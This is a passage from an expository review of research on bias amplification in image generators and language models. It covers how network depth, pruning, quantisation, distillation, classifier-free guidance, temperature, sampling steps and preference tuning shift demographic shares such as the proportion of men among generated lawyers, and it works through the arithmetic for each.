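Amplification was strongest early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the skew and only gradually learned the exceptions. Hall and colleagues also swapped the two tasks, so that the network had to detect the reversal and the object in the picture was the misleading cue. Early in training, the networks then reduced the skew instead of amplifying it. The researchers also blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the misleading cue. The networks amplified the skew when the cue was clearly more visible than the class and reduced it when the cue was faint.

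These results explain well why a labelling program might rely on the presence of a kitchen to decide a person's gender. They do not apply directly to an image generator, which has no single correct label to choose.

### A theory of gaps between groups

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically how size and training time affect the difference in a simple model's accuracy between two groups. This difference corresponds to the worse quality that some groups receive from a generator.

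In their model, each example is a list of *d* numbers, and its correct answer is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The weights, the spread of the numbers and the amount of noise can differ between the groups. The program mixes the *d* numbers at random into *m* new ones and fits one parameter to each, so *m* represents the size of the model. Training on *n* examples minimises

average of (prediction − answer)² + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

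A smaller λ has roughly the same effect as longer training.

The researchers compare one model trained on both groups with two models trained separately:

amplification ratio = error gap of the joint model ÷ error gap between the separate models

If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 and the joint model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17, the gap doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, so the ratio is 2.

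The main result is a formula for the joint model's error on each group when *n*, *d* and *m* are all large. One part of the error would remain even without noise. The other part is a weighted sum of the noise from both groups, with weights that depend on the groups' sizes and spreads, on λ, and on the ratios *d*/*n* and *m*/*n*. Because the groups share parameters, noise in one group's answers adds to the error on the other.

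The ratio can therefore exceed 1 even if the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading cue. When there are more features than examples, the ratio peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. In the case the researchers used to study training time, models with more parameters than examples generally widened the gap, more so with longer training, while models with fewer parameters than examples narrowed it.

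One experiment tested a prediction of the theory on pictures of red and green digits, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. As predicted, a single network trained on both colours had a much smaller gap between them than separate networks for each colour, because the cleaner red examples also helped with the green ones.

Large language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so the theory, taken literally, would place them among the models that narrow the gap. But the theory covers linear models, and Subramonian and colleagues did not test it on language models. Their ratio also does not indicate how many male lawyers a generator would draw.

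### What diffusion models learn first

Diffusion models also learn simple patterns before complex ones, according to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026). Whether this harms a minority depends on its size. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified network trained on two clusters of artificial data. When the data was split 70 to 30 between the clusters, both became recognisable at about the same point in denoising.

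A much rarer group emerges later. If a picture has *N* colour values and the group's share is *N*^(−*a*), the group becomes recognisable at a noise time of roughly

(1 − *a*)/2 × log *N*

where zero is the finished picture. With 10,000 colour values, a group that makes up 1% of the data has *a* = 0.5 and emerges at half the noise time of a common group. For a group that makes up 0.1%, such as the lawyers in wheelchairs in the earlier example, the figure is a quarter. This delay could matter because the broad layout of a picture forms early in denoising. For men and women among lawyers, the theory predicts hardly any delay.

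The variety within a group affected learning more than its share of the data did. The network learned the more varied group first and also started copying it first. Nicoletti and colleagues found the same order of copying in ordinary diffusion models trained on small pictures of clothes. They paired sneakers, the least varied category, with each of nine others. When a developer stops training, the model may therefore already copy pictures of one group while still drawing another badly. In the theory, giving the neglected group more weight evens out the learning but widens the gap in copying. None of these experiments measured how often the models drew each group.

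### Deeper image generators

*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) measured output shares in diffusion models trained without prompts on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which 41.7% of the people are men. The networks had between two and six encoding stages, which turn the picture into an increasingly abstract summary. Each model generated 10,000 faces.

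| Encoding stages | Men among generated faces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.3% |
| 2, with many more parameters | 40.9% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 30.4% |
| 6 | 28.9% |

The deepest model increased the female majority by almost 13 percentage points, far more than the sampling error of about one point. The wide model with two stages stayed close to the training data, so the number of parameters alone does not explain the change. A standard measure of variety improved with depth, from 22.9 to 29.1, while the gender balance got worse, so a developer who looked only at the variety score would have chosen the most skewed model.

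Hakemi and colleagues think that a deep network merges neighbouring training pictures and gives the result the majority's type. If every merged group held three random pictures of lawyers, 70% of them men, men would be the majority in 78% of the groups, or in 90% if each group held nine pictures. Their argument is weakest in assuming that a merged group always yields the majority type. If the model instead drew at random within each group, it would still show 70% men.

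The result also conflicts with the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose diffusion models shifted clear-cut attributes such as "male" by less than one point on average on the same collection. The two teams used different networks and training procedures. Hakemi and colleagues also give only one figure for each depth, without the spread between training runs. Depth is a plausible cause of amplification in this type of network, but repeated runs would provide much stronger evidence. The effect may not occur in most new image generators, because they use transformers, which do not shrink the picture from stage to stage.

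### Shrinking a finished model

Developers compress models to save memory and computation. Pruning sets many parameters to zero. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits instead of 14 at 16 bits. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, that needs more computation to run.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table converts the relative changes the researchers reported into error rates.

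| Error | Full model | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Non-blond women labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% |
| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.91% |

The first two rows show the paper's best-known result, a relative increase of 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. But the rate of missed blond people rose more for women, and total errors rose about a quarter for both. The age results are clearer evidence of uneven harm, since total errors rose 49% for older men and 8% for younger men.

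A model can make more errors without producing a larger skew. The pruned model made more mistakes about individuals than the full model, but it labelled roughly 2.0% of men as blond, which matches the actual share if the test pictures have the same mix as the training pictures. The full model labelled roughly 1.7% of men as blond.

Storing the parameters in 8 bits did much less harm than heavy pruning and left the accuracy at 94.65%. A later paper, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), reports that networks with up to 90% of their parameters removed may show no added bias if developers prune all layers together and train the networks further.

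Compressing a language model can also change its bias towards particular groups while barely changing the average. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) tested compressed models on BBQ, a set of questions in which a stereotype suggests one of the answers. The average bias score changed little, but for one model with 13 billion parameters, two methods of quantisation raised the score for age by 9.4 and 10.6 points and slightly lowered the score for combinations of race and gender. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) used 13 tests and also concluded that quantisation can strengthen or weaken bias in unexpected ways. Developers who quantise a model therefore need to test the compressed version group by group. There seems to be no comparable study of quantised image generators.

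Distillation is common for image generators because it can cut the number of denoising steps to a handful. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) describes reduced variety as a known drawback of distillation. Earlier work it cites traced part of the loss to the first step, where the distilled model fixes the picture's structure too early. Using the slower original model for that step restored some of the variety.

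*BIGbench* (2024) offers two reasons why distilled generators might also amplify social bias. The teacher gives more confident outputs for common cases, so the student learns those best, and a smaller student tends to rely on prominent features and lose marginal ones. Both are plausible, but a model can lose variety without becoming more skewed. For example, a student could draw nearly identical men and nearly identical women while keeping the teacher's 70 to 30 ratio of men to women.

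### Small language models on different texts

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of model size from that of data by training models of different sizes on the same text. They used BERT, a model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it, in four sizes from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They trained each size separately on Wikipedia, on English web text from Common Crawl, and on both combined, which gave 12 models, each trained for 8,000 steps.

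For each of 28 occupations, the team compared the model's probability for each pronoun with its usual probability when the occupation was hidden:

gap = log(P(she | nurse) ÷ P(she)) − log(P(he | nurse) ÷ P(he))

If "nurse" triples the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the gap is log 6, or 1.79. A gap of zero means the occupation favours neither pronoun.

As the models got larger, the gaps grew slightly in those trained on Wikipedia, seemed to shrink in those trained on web text, and showed no consistent trend in those trained on both. Differences between the training texts may explain this. For example, "professor" appeared with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia than in the web text, and most of Wikipedia's biographies are about men.

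The team also had the models complete sentences about some 50 groups, such as Muslims and elderly people, and scored how negative the completions were. On this test, larger models generally produced more negative completions, and models trained on web text produced the most negative ones. Web text also contained more negative sentences about most of the groups than Wikipedia did. Larger networks fit their data more closely, so they may have learned more of the negativity in it.

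Larger models had looked more biased on the earlier test, but they looked less biased after Ali and colleagues trained the models further to detect toxic comments. They were then less likely than smaller models to flag harmless sentences that mentioned one of the groups, whichever texts they were first trained on. Models of all sizes still flagged sentences with words such as "gay" unusually often. These models are tiny by current standards, and the short training may have affected some sizes more than others.

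### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Large language models often avoid openly prejudiced statements but still treat groups differently when a test is indirect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested models on hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke, without naming their race. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

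The models linked the dialect to stereotypes more negative than any researchers had recorded among people in the US. Training on human feedback did not remove this covert prejudice and could widen the gap between it and the models' answers to direct questions about race. An employer or court that checked a model only with such questions would have missed the problem.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of a paper Bai and colleagues published in 2025, adapted a psychological test of word associations. GPT-4 showed bias on this test but not on three existing benchmarks. *Could you be wrong* (2025) explains that the model receives two names, such as John and Sara, and has to match each word in a list, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", with one of them. Most models that passed the explicit tests still produced racist,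 sexist or other stereotyped pairings.

The matching task forces a choice, as the classifier at the start does. If a model gives its most likely answer, it could pair "kitchen" with Sara nearly every time even if it only slightly prefers that pairing. The test is good evidence that the association exists, but it can exaggerate its strength. In *Could you be wrong*, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias when asked to reconsider its pairings. A model can therefore make an association and also be able to recognise it as a stereotype.

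Scale seems to affect explicit and implicit bias differently. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that explicit bias fell significantly with more parameters and more training data, while implicit bias tended to grow. Alignment training suppressed explicit bias but had only a limited effect on implicit bias. Having models reason before they answer may do more to reduce implicit bias, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reduction in some cases.

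### Newer and larger language models

*CoBia* (2025) found no clear relation between size and bias across five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tests partly used constructed conversations designed to bring out concealed bias. The 32-billion-parameter model did best, and the researchers could not explain why.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) includes more recent open models. In one experiment, the researchers told each model to give random answers to questions about social groups. A score near zero means the model showed no systematic preference. The table gives some results for three collections of questions.

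| Model | StereoSet | RedditBias | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 58.8 | 63.3 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 34.7 | 45.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 32.4 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | −1.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | −5.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 120 billion | 2.8 | 9.3 | 4.0 |

The four Qwen models are similar in size, so size cannot explain most of the improvement between them. Some of it may come from a better ability to follow the instruction to answer at random rather than from weaker associations. The comparison does not include the strongest closed models of late 2026.

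In the same study, models with more parameters were significantly more biased in 9 of 15 tests when a question made the model compare groups. When each question concerned only one group, this was true in 1 of 15 tests, about as many as chance would produce. Whether larger models appear more biased can therefore depend on how a benchmark's questions are worded.

The results also depend on the subject of the bias. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured bias for or against politicians, countries and companies, and found more of it in larger models. Newer Qwen models scored slightly worse than older ones of the same size (0.217 against 0.182), which is the opposite of the trend in the table.

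On this evidence, larger language models are less likely to express a prejudice openly, but greater size does not reliably remove the associations behind it.

### A comparison of 103 image generators

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compared 103 open generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model drew three pictures for each of 100 objects, such as an apple. One program described the pictures in words, and another checked whether the requested object was there. The researchers combined three measures:

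score = −[ln *B* + ln(1 − *H*) + ln(1 − *M*)]

*B* is larger when unrequested objects are spread more evenly, rather than a few appearing repeatedly. *H* measures the mismatch between the objects requested and those shown, so an apple tree counts against a model asked for an apple. *M* is the share of pictures in which the checking program did not recognise the requested object. A higher score means more bias in this sense.

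| Type of model | Average score | Requested object not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose ("foundation") | −1.60 | 0.2% |
| Photorealistic | −1.59 | 0.04% |
| Art styles | −1.16 | 5.4% |
| Animation and anime | −1.15 | 8.3% |

General-purpose models became less biased over the 28 months, while the art and animation models became more biased. The increase is partly intentional, because hobbyists train a general model further on one style or set of characters. For example, a model made to draw Pokémon will draw them even when asked for other things.

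The study did not measure gender or race, so a generator that showed only men as lawyers could score the same as one that showed equal numbers of men and women. The study's results support the claim that general-purpose generators follow prompts more closely than before, but not that they have become less sexist or racist.

The individual scores do not show a simple benefit from size either. Stable Diffusion improved from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.77 in the large model of version 3.5, but the medium model of version 3.5 did better, at −1.94. Distillation had no consistent effect. SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored better than the original (−2.00 against −1.69), while SDXL-Turbo scored worse than its original (−1.29 against −1.45). With only 300 pictures per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

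### Why released models cannot settle the question

Stable Diffusion 3.5 differs from 1.4 in network design, text encoders, training data and captions as well as size, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size on bias. Suppose a small, old generator trained on web captions shows men in 83% of its pictures of lawyers, and a large, new one trained on rewritten captions shows them in 70%. If the small model would also show men in 70% after training on the new captions, then the captions, rather than size, account for the 13-point difference.

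Models of different sizes in one family are easier to compare, but they can still differ in other ways. Developers sometimes train the smaller ones on the outputs of the largest, or train them differently afterward. Even with identical data, a larger model usually reaches a lower training error, so the comparison mixes the effect of its size with the effect of fitting the data more closely.

A cleaner experiment would train models of two sizes on each of two datasets and test all four models before and after any later tuning. If the two sizes were 7 and 70 billion parameters and each model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the four runs would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier and cost about $2.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. With only one run of each, some differences between the models would still be due to chance, like those between the five copies of one generator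 in *No Safe Dose*.

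## How guidance and sampling settings favour the common case

The share of men among generated lawyers also depends on the settings used to run the trained model. These control how closely the model follows the prompt, how many denoising steps it takes and, for text, how often it picks an unlikely word. Changing them can make the same model's output either less skewed than its training data or more skewed.

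### The guidance formula

Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021 to make pictures clearer and closer to the prompt. During training, the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so the network learns to remove noise both with and without a description. In each round of generation, the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with the empty text. Each run gives a score, which is the direction of change that would make the noisy picture more probable. The program combines the two:

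guided score = score with prompt + *w* × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

The guidance scale is *w*. At *w* = 0, only the prompt's own score remains. Larger values push the picture further towards what distinguishes pictures matching the prompt from pictures in general, so repeated runs look more alike. Much software counts from 1 instead of 0, so the usual setting of 7.5 in early versions of Stable Diffusion is *w* = 6.5 in this formula. All values of *w* below follow the formula.

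A score is the slope of a logarithm of a probability, so adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. The guided score is the slope for a distribution in which each picture has a probability proportional to

p(picture | prompt) × [p(picture | prompt) ÷ p(picture)]^*w*

The part in brackets is large for pictures that are much more common with this prompt than without it. If gender were the only respect in which pictures of lawyers differed from other pictures, the odds of a man would become

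new odds = odds among lawyers × (odds among lawyers ÷ odds among all pictures)^*w*

The table applies this to a model whose unguided lawyers are 70% men.

| Guidance scale | Men are 50% of all pictures | Men are 70% | Men are 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| *w* = 1 | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| *w* = 2 | 93% | 70% | 44% |
| *w* = 6.5 | 99.8% | 70% | 7% |

Guidance exaggerates how pictures matching the prompt differ from the average training picture. Suppose most lawyers in the training pictures are men, but fewer than 80%. If men make up half of the people in all the training pictures, lawyers are male more often than average, so guidance adds men. If men make up 80%, lawyers are female more often than average, so guidance adds women until they become the majority.

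### Where the formula breaks down

The last row of the table is far too extreme. Seshadri and colleagues found that men made up between 52% and 92% of Stable Diffusion's lawyers, depending on the prompt. One reason for the mismatch is that pictures of lawyers differ from other pictures in much more than gender. Another is that guided sampling reweights the noisy pictures at each noise level separately. This gives a different result from reweighting the clean pictures and then adding noise, so the samples do not come from the reweighted distribution.

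Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of the two most common sampling methods produces the reweighted distribution. *What does guidance do?* (2024) reached the same conclusion in a simple worked setting. For a related kind of model that fills in discrete symbols, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the results differ from the formula at every positive *w*, and that guidance at *w* = 1 changed the output only slightly. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of a shift than its size.

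Guidance can also tip a balance that the formula would leave alone. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified case exactly. They treated the pictures for one prompt as several clusters and the pictures without a prompt as a single broad cloud. In this case, guidance moves each cluster away from the average by a factor of 1 + *w*. It also favours pictures near the one that the network would make from a starting noise of exactly zero, with

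weight ∝ exp(−*w* / (2 + 2*w*) × squared size of the starting noise)

The fraction in front stays below one half however large *w* becomes, and the researchers proved that the concentration is limited.

A test on a FLUX model used prompts that gave a nearly even split without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance rose, more of the pictures fell on the side predicted by the zero-noise picture, but some of the other kind remained even at high settings. The test did not include gender. If the same thing happens with people, a model could still produce an uneven split for an occupation it had learned as half men and half women.

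### How guidance shifts occupations

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separated the effects of guidance and training. They first trained a small diffusion model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the widening between the two lowest settings. The result without guidance agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who found that diffusion models trained on faces and run without guidance kept the gender ratio almost unchanged.

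The researchers then tried an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers image generation. When they trained the classifier on data with the colours reversed, the same diffusion model's images shifted in the opposite direction. The direction of the shift therefore came from the guidance, not the majority in the model's own data.

One test compared images of people generated at low and high guidance by Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, using four prompts for each of 25 occupations with US workforce statistics. On FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the share of the gender that is the majority in the real workforce in 96% of the male-dominated cases but only 40% of the female-dominated ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75% and 71%.

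The reweighting formula offers an explanation. Under the formula, guidance should change nothing when the share of women for an occupation equals the share among all the model's pictures. The researchers found that guidance changed nothing at 61% women on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% on FLUX.2, so both models seem to draw more women than men without a prompt. An occupation with 55% women is then more male than the model's average, and *w* = 1 would cut the share of women to 47%.

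To test this, the researchers altered the empty text to lean more towards men. The balance points moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female occupations narrowed. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although the 61% and 63% are estimates. In the experiment with coloured digits, the same method estimated 45% when the true average was 50%.

The result also helps explain why Girrbach and colleagues found that generators from the same two families enlarged male majorities more often than female ones. If a developer added pictures of women to the training data in general, but not pictures of women as lawyers or engineers, guidance could push those occupations further towards men. Kim and colleagues suspect that the developers did some rebalancing of this kind, but the developers have not published the training data.

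With more than two groups, guidance does not always increase the majority's share. Kim and colleagues labelled images from Stable Diffusion 3 with four racial categories and found that guidance enlarged the majority for "author" but shrank it for "singer" and "scientist".

### Digits, faces and a portrait of a lawyer

Roos and colleagues varied more settings while keeping each trained network fixed. They used digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, faces in which young people were mostly women and old people mostly men, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". For the digits, a program read the colour directly from the picture. For the faces and lawyers, the researchers asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the person was male.

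The first experiments varied guidance in models trained on two kinds of digit, 90% or 99% of which had the expected colour. The generated images were less skewed than the training data when guidance was low and there were few denoising steps, but more skewed than the data when guidance was high. In the experiments with faces, the skew also increased with guidance.

A version with ten digits and ten colours behaved differently. At *w* = 12, the network exaggerated pure colours such as red and blue but produced too little orange and violet. Grey, the colour of 90% of the nines in the training data, vanished. The ten colours average out close to grey, and guidance pushes pictures away from the average. A strong majority in the training data can therefore disappear if it resembles the average picture.

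The results for faces are harder to interpret because the paper gives two values for the skew in that dataset: 95% in the description and 99.5% in some of the figure captions. If a generator returned 97%, it would be amplifying the skew if the true value were 95%, but reducing it if the true value were 99.5%.

The number of denoising steps also mattered. Using more steps follows the path from noise to picture more accurately but takes longer. In one digit experiment, changing only this setting raised the share of digits with the expected colour from 46% to 74%, although the digits looked about equally good. The paper is also unclear about the training skew in that run, so the result doesn't show how much of the rise was amplification.

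For the lawyers, the researchers used between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. The smallest sample had 673 pictures, so a change of this size is unlikely to be chance. Roos and colleagues do not call it amplification because they had no suitable baseline for lawyers in LAION. A score that predicts how much people like a picture stopped improving early on, while the share of men kept rising. Stopping at that point would give slightly more women with no loss of measured quality, but almost all the pictures would still show men.

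### Fresh noise during generation

Some sampling methods add new noise at every step, as in the original procedure, while others follow a fixed path from the starting noise. In the small digit models, the number of steps changed the skew only when the program added noise, and more noise gave a stronger skew. Generation started at a noise level of 80 and ended at 0, and noise added above 40 or below 5 had almost no effect. The background colour was probably not yet determined above 40 and was already fixed below 5. Stable Diffusion did not fit this pattern exactly, because the share of men in its images changed with the number of steps even on a fixed path.

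Roos and colleagues suggest a different cause for each of these effects. High guidance makes pictures resemble a typical member of their class, which usually has the majority's colour or gender. With few steps, early numerical errors move some pictures away from the common cases, and later steps turn them into realistic but rarer ones. They suggest that added noise makes unfinished pictures jump between paths, most of which lead to the majority.

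The explanation for added noise is incomplete. Suppose that 70 of 100 unfinished pictures are heading for a man, and that noise moves ten of the 100 to a path chosen at random. On average, seven of those ten were heading for a man before the move and seven are afterwards, so the share stays at 70%. To raise it, the noise would have to move pictures onto paths leading to a man more than 70% of the time, and the paper does not show why it would. The researchers had expected random deviations to produce more rare pictures, and they still suggest early noise as a possible remedy, although added noise had the opposite effect in their measurements.

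They acknowledge that they often changed one setting while holding the others fixed, and so may have missed combined effects. Their results still make it hard to describe a model's skew without specifying the settings used. They propose that output from a very large number of sampling steps comes closest to what the network has learned. On that view, the weaker skew with few steps is a useful side effect of inaccurate calculation.

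### Generators that need only a few steps

*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* compares Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which runs its network 56 times per picture, with a distilled student model that runs its network four times. The student's pictures from the same prompt differed less from one another, scoring 0.214 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.269 for the original model.

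The training objective allows the loss of a minority but does not require it. Many students learn by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the reverse direction, which penalises them for making pictures that the teacher would rarely make, but not for omitting pictures that the teacher does make. If the teacher shows 70% men, a student that shows only men has a divergence of log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. Under ordinary training the penalty would be infinite, as it was for the model that always predicted "his". The reverse divergence is still lowest when the student also shows 70% men.

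The researchers recovered the variety by adding a small set of trained constants to the student's first step. The "bias" in the paper's title is the technical term for such constants. The score rose to 0.294, above the teacher's, while two measures of human preference fell by 0.7% and 1.5%. The researchers measured visual variety in general, so the result does not show whether the student had generated fewer images of women or whether the added constants restored any.

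Distillation can also make the effects of guidance permanent. The teacher in this comparison ran at *w* = 6, and the student learned to imitate its guided pictures without using guidance itself. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the distilled model inherits any skew from guidance. Its users cannot remove that skew by turning guidance off.

### Temperature in language models

The closest equivalent of guidance in a language model is temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1, it draws from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "his" 70% and "her" 30%, then *T* = 0.5 squares both numbers:

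0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 = 84%

Guidance at *w* = 1 produces the same shift when half of all pictures show men. As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the program always takes the likeliest word and the split becomes 100 to 0. Raising *T* to 2 narrows the split to 60 to 40. Many programs also discard the least likely words, for example by keeping only the smallest set that covers 90% of the probability. If "his" has 92% and "her" 8%, that set contains only "his", so the program never writes "her".

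*SPAGBias* (2026) tested whether language models associate particular places with men or women. One small model from DeepSeek assigned almost the same probability to answers about a man and about a woman, but at a temperature near zero it often gave only the slightly likelier answer. Temperature had little effect on most of the other models.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also found that temperature had little effect on the sex that four chatbots assigned to patients. At *T* = 0.5, ChatGPT chose female in 70% of cases and Gemini in 36%, and these totals barely changed at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0. All four models made every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male. Temperature has little effect on a near-certain choice, since a probability of 99% at *T* = 1 becomes 99.99% at *T* = 0.5.

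The same arithmetic limits how much a high temperature can help. At *T* = 1.5, a probability of 99% falls only to about 96%. *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o strongly preferred 7 when asked for a random digit, and that this preference weakened at *T* = 1.5 but did not disappear. Training on human ratings can make a model's choices more one-sided before anyone sets a temperature.

Averages can also hide an effect of sampling settings. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5 on stories about 60 occupations. Women were 78.6% of the main characters at *T* = 1 and 81.7% when the model always chose the most likely word. The overall share barely changed, but a model that always chooses the most likely word writes the same story each time it receives the same prompt, so the main character for any given prompt is either always a woman or always a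 man.

### Text models that fill in blanks

*Who Gets Unmasked?* mainly studies a newer kind of language model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step, the default method in LLaDA, one of these models, drafts a word for every blank and keeps the drafts with the highest probabilities. If it drafts "she" where "he" was more likely, that draft has a low probability, so the program tends to discard it and try again later.

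Che and colleagues estimated that this rule multiplies the odds in favour of the likelier option by about 2.3, so an option with a 40% chance would appear 22% of the time. They compared the stories with the model's probabilities, read from the empty row before any text was written. For a story about a manager, the probability of a woman was 66%, but only 21% of the stories produced by the default method were about a woman.

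Favouring the likelier option cannot explain that reversal, because the likelier option was a woman. The order in which the program filled in the blanks also mattered. When it started with its most confident predictions, it wrote surrounding text that suited a man, and this text then influenced the pronoun. For occupations that the model rated as balanced, 55% of the characters were men when the program filled in one word at a time, and 80% were men when it filled in four at a time to save computing.

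### Correcting the balance without retraining

The simplest correction is to turn guidance down, but this usually makes pictures follow the prompt less closely. Kim and colleagues instead kept the guidance and changed the empty text for each prompt until low and high settings gave similar shares of women. On FLUX.2, this reduced the variation in the share of women across five settings from 15.9 to 8.4 percentage points for an average occupation. Scores for how well the pictures matched the prompt and how much people would like them stayed almost the same.

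This method removes only the bias that guidance adds. At its worst setting, the average occupation on FLUX.2 was still 36 points from an equal split, down from 44. Finding the right text also requires generating pictures at different settings. A quicker version needs only ten trial pictures per prompt but corrects less.

The method also helps with models that developers have already trained to be fairer. One such version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been balanced at the default setting, but the share of women in its images varied by 19.3 points as guidance changed. An audit at the default setting alone would have missed this variation, which the new empty text cut to 9.4 points.

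Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, aim for an equal split of men and women. Their program makes a rough preview of each picture and assigns half of the pictures to each gender, based on which previews look more male or more female. During roughly the first half of denoising, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to compare it with "a male person" and "a female person". It then adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt, while a second measure keeps the picture close to the requested profession.

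For six professions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the method lowered a score for gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26. It also raised the time per picture from 3.2 to 37.3 seconds and nearly tripled peak memory use.

The effect on image quality is less certain. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real pictures, improved from 259 to 226 with the main prompt. But the real pictures came from the gender-balanced FairFace collection, so a more balanced output could score better for that reason alone. With a differently worded prompt, FID got worse, from 275 to 304. This comparison may contain a mistake, because the paper's starting scores for this wording are identical to those it gives elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

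For the text models that fill in blanks, Che and colleagues found a correction that needs much less computing. Their program first chooses the main character's pronoun, using either the model's own probabilities or an equal split, and then generates the rest of the story as usual. This takes one extra run of the network, or about 2% more computing for a typical story. The results came within 1.4 points of an equal split, and the stories became more fluent. The method works because a single early word largely settles a character's gender. An image generator has no such word to fix in advance unless the program adds "man" or "woman" to the prompt.

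## How human ratings and developers' instructions steer the output

Developers sometimes add "man" or "woman" to a prompt before the image model receives it. They also train most models further on human judgements of which outputs are better. Either step can move the share of men among generated lawyers well away from the 70% in the training data.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference tuning starts with a model that already works. The model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each output a number, called its reward, so that

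P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Outputs with equal rewards each win half of the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time.

The generator then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With no other constraint, the generator would drift towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

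objective = average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from earlier sections, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. The best possible result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

For a choice between a man and a woman, this becomes

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

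Suppose 70% of the lawyers in a model's pictures are men. If pictures of male and female lawyers earn the same reward, that share stays at 70%. If raters instead choose the man in 52 of 100 comparisons between equally good pictures, the reward for pictures of men is higher by log(52/48), or 0.08.

| β | Men among generated lawyers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% |
| 0.1 | 83.9% |
| 0.05 | 92.0% |

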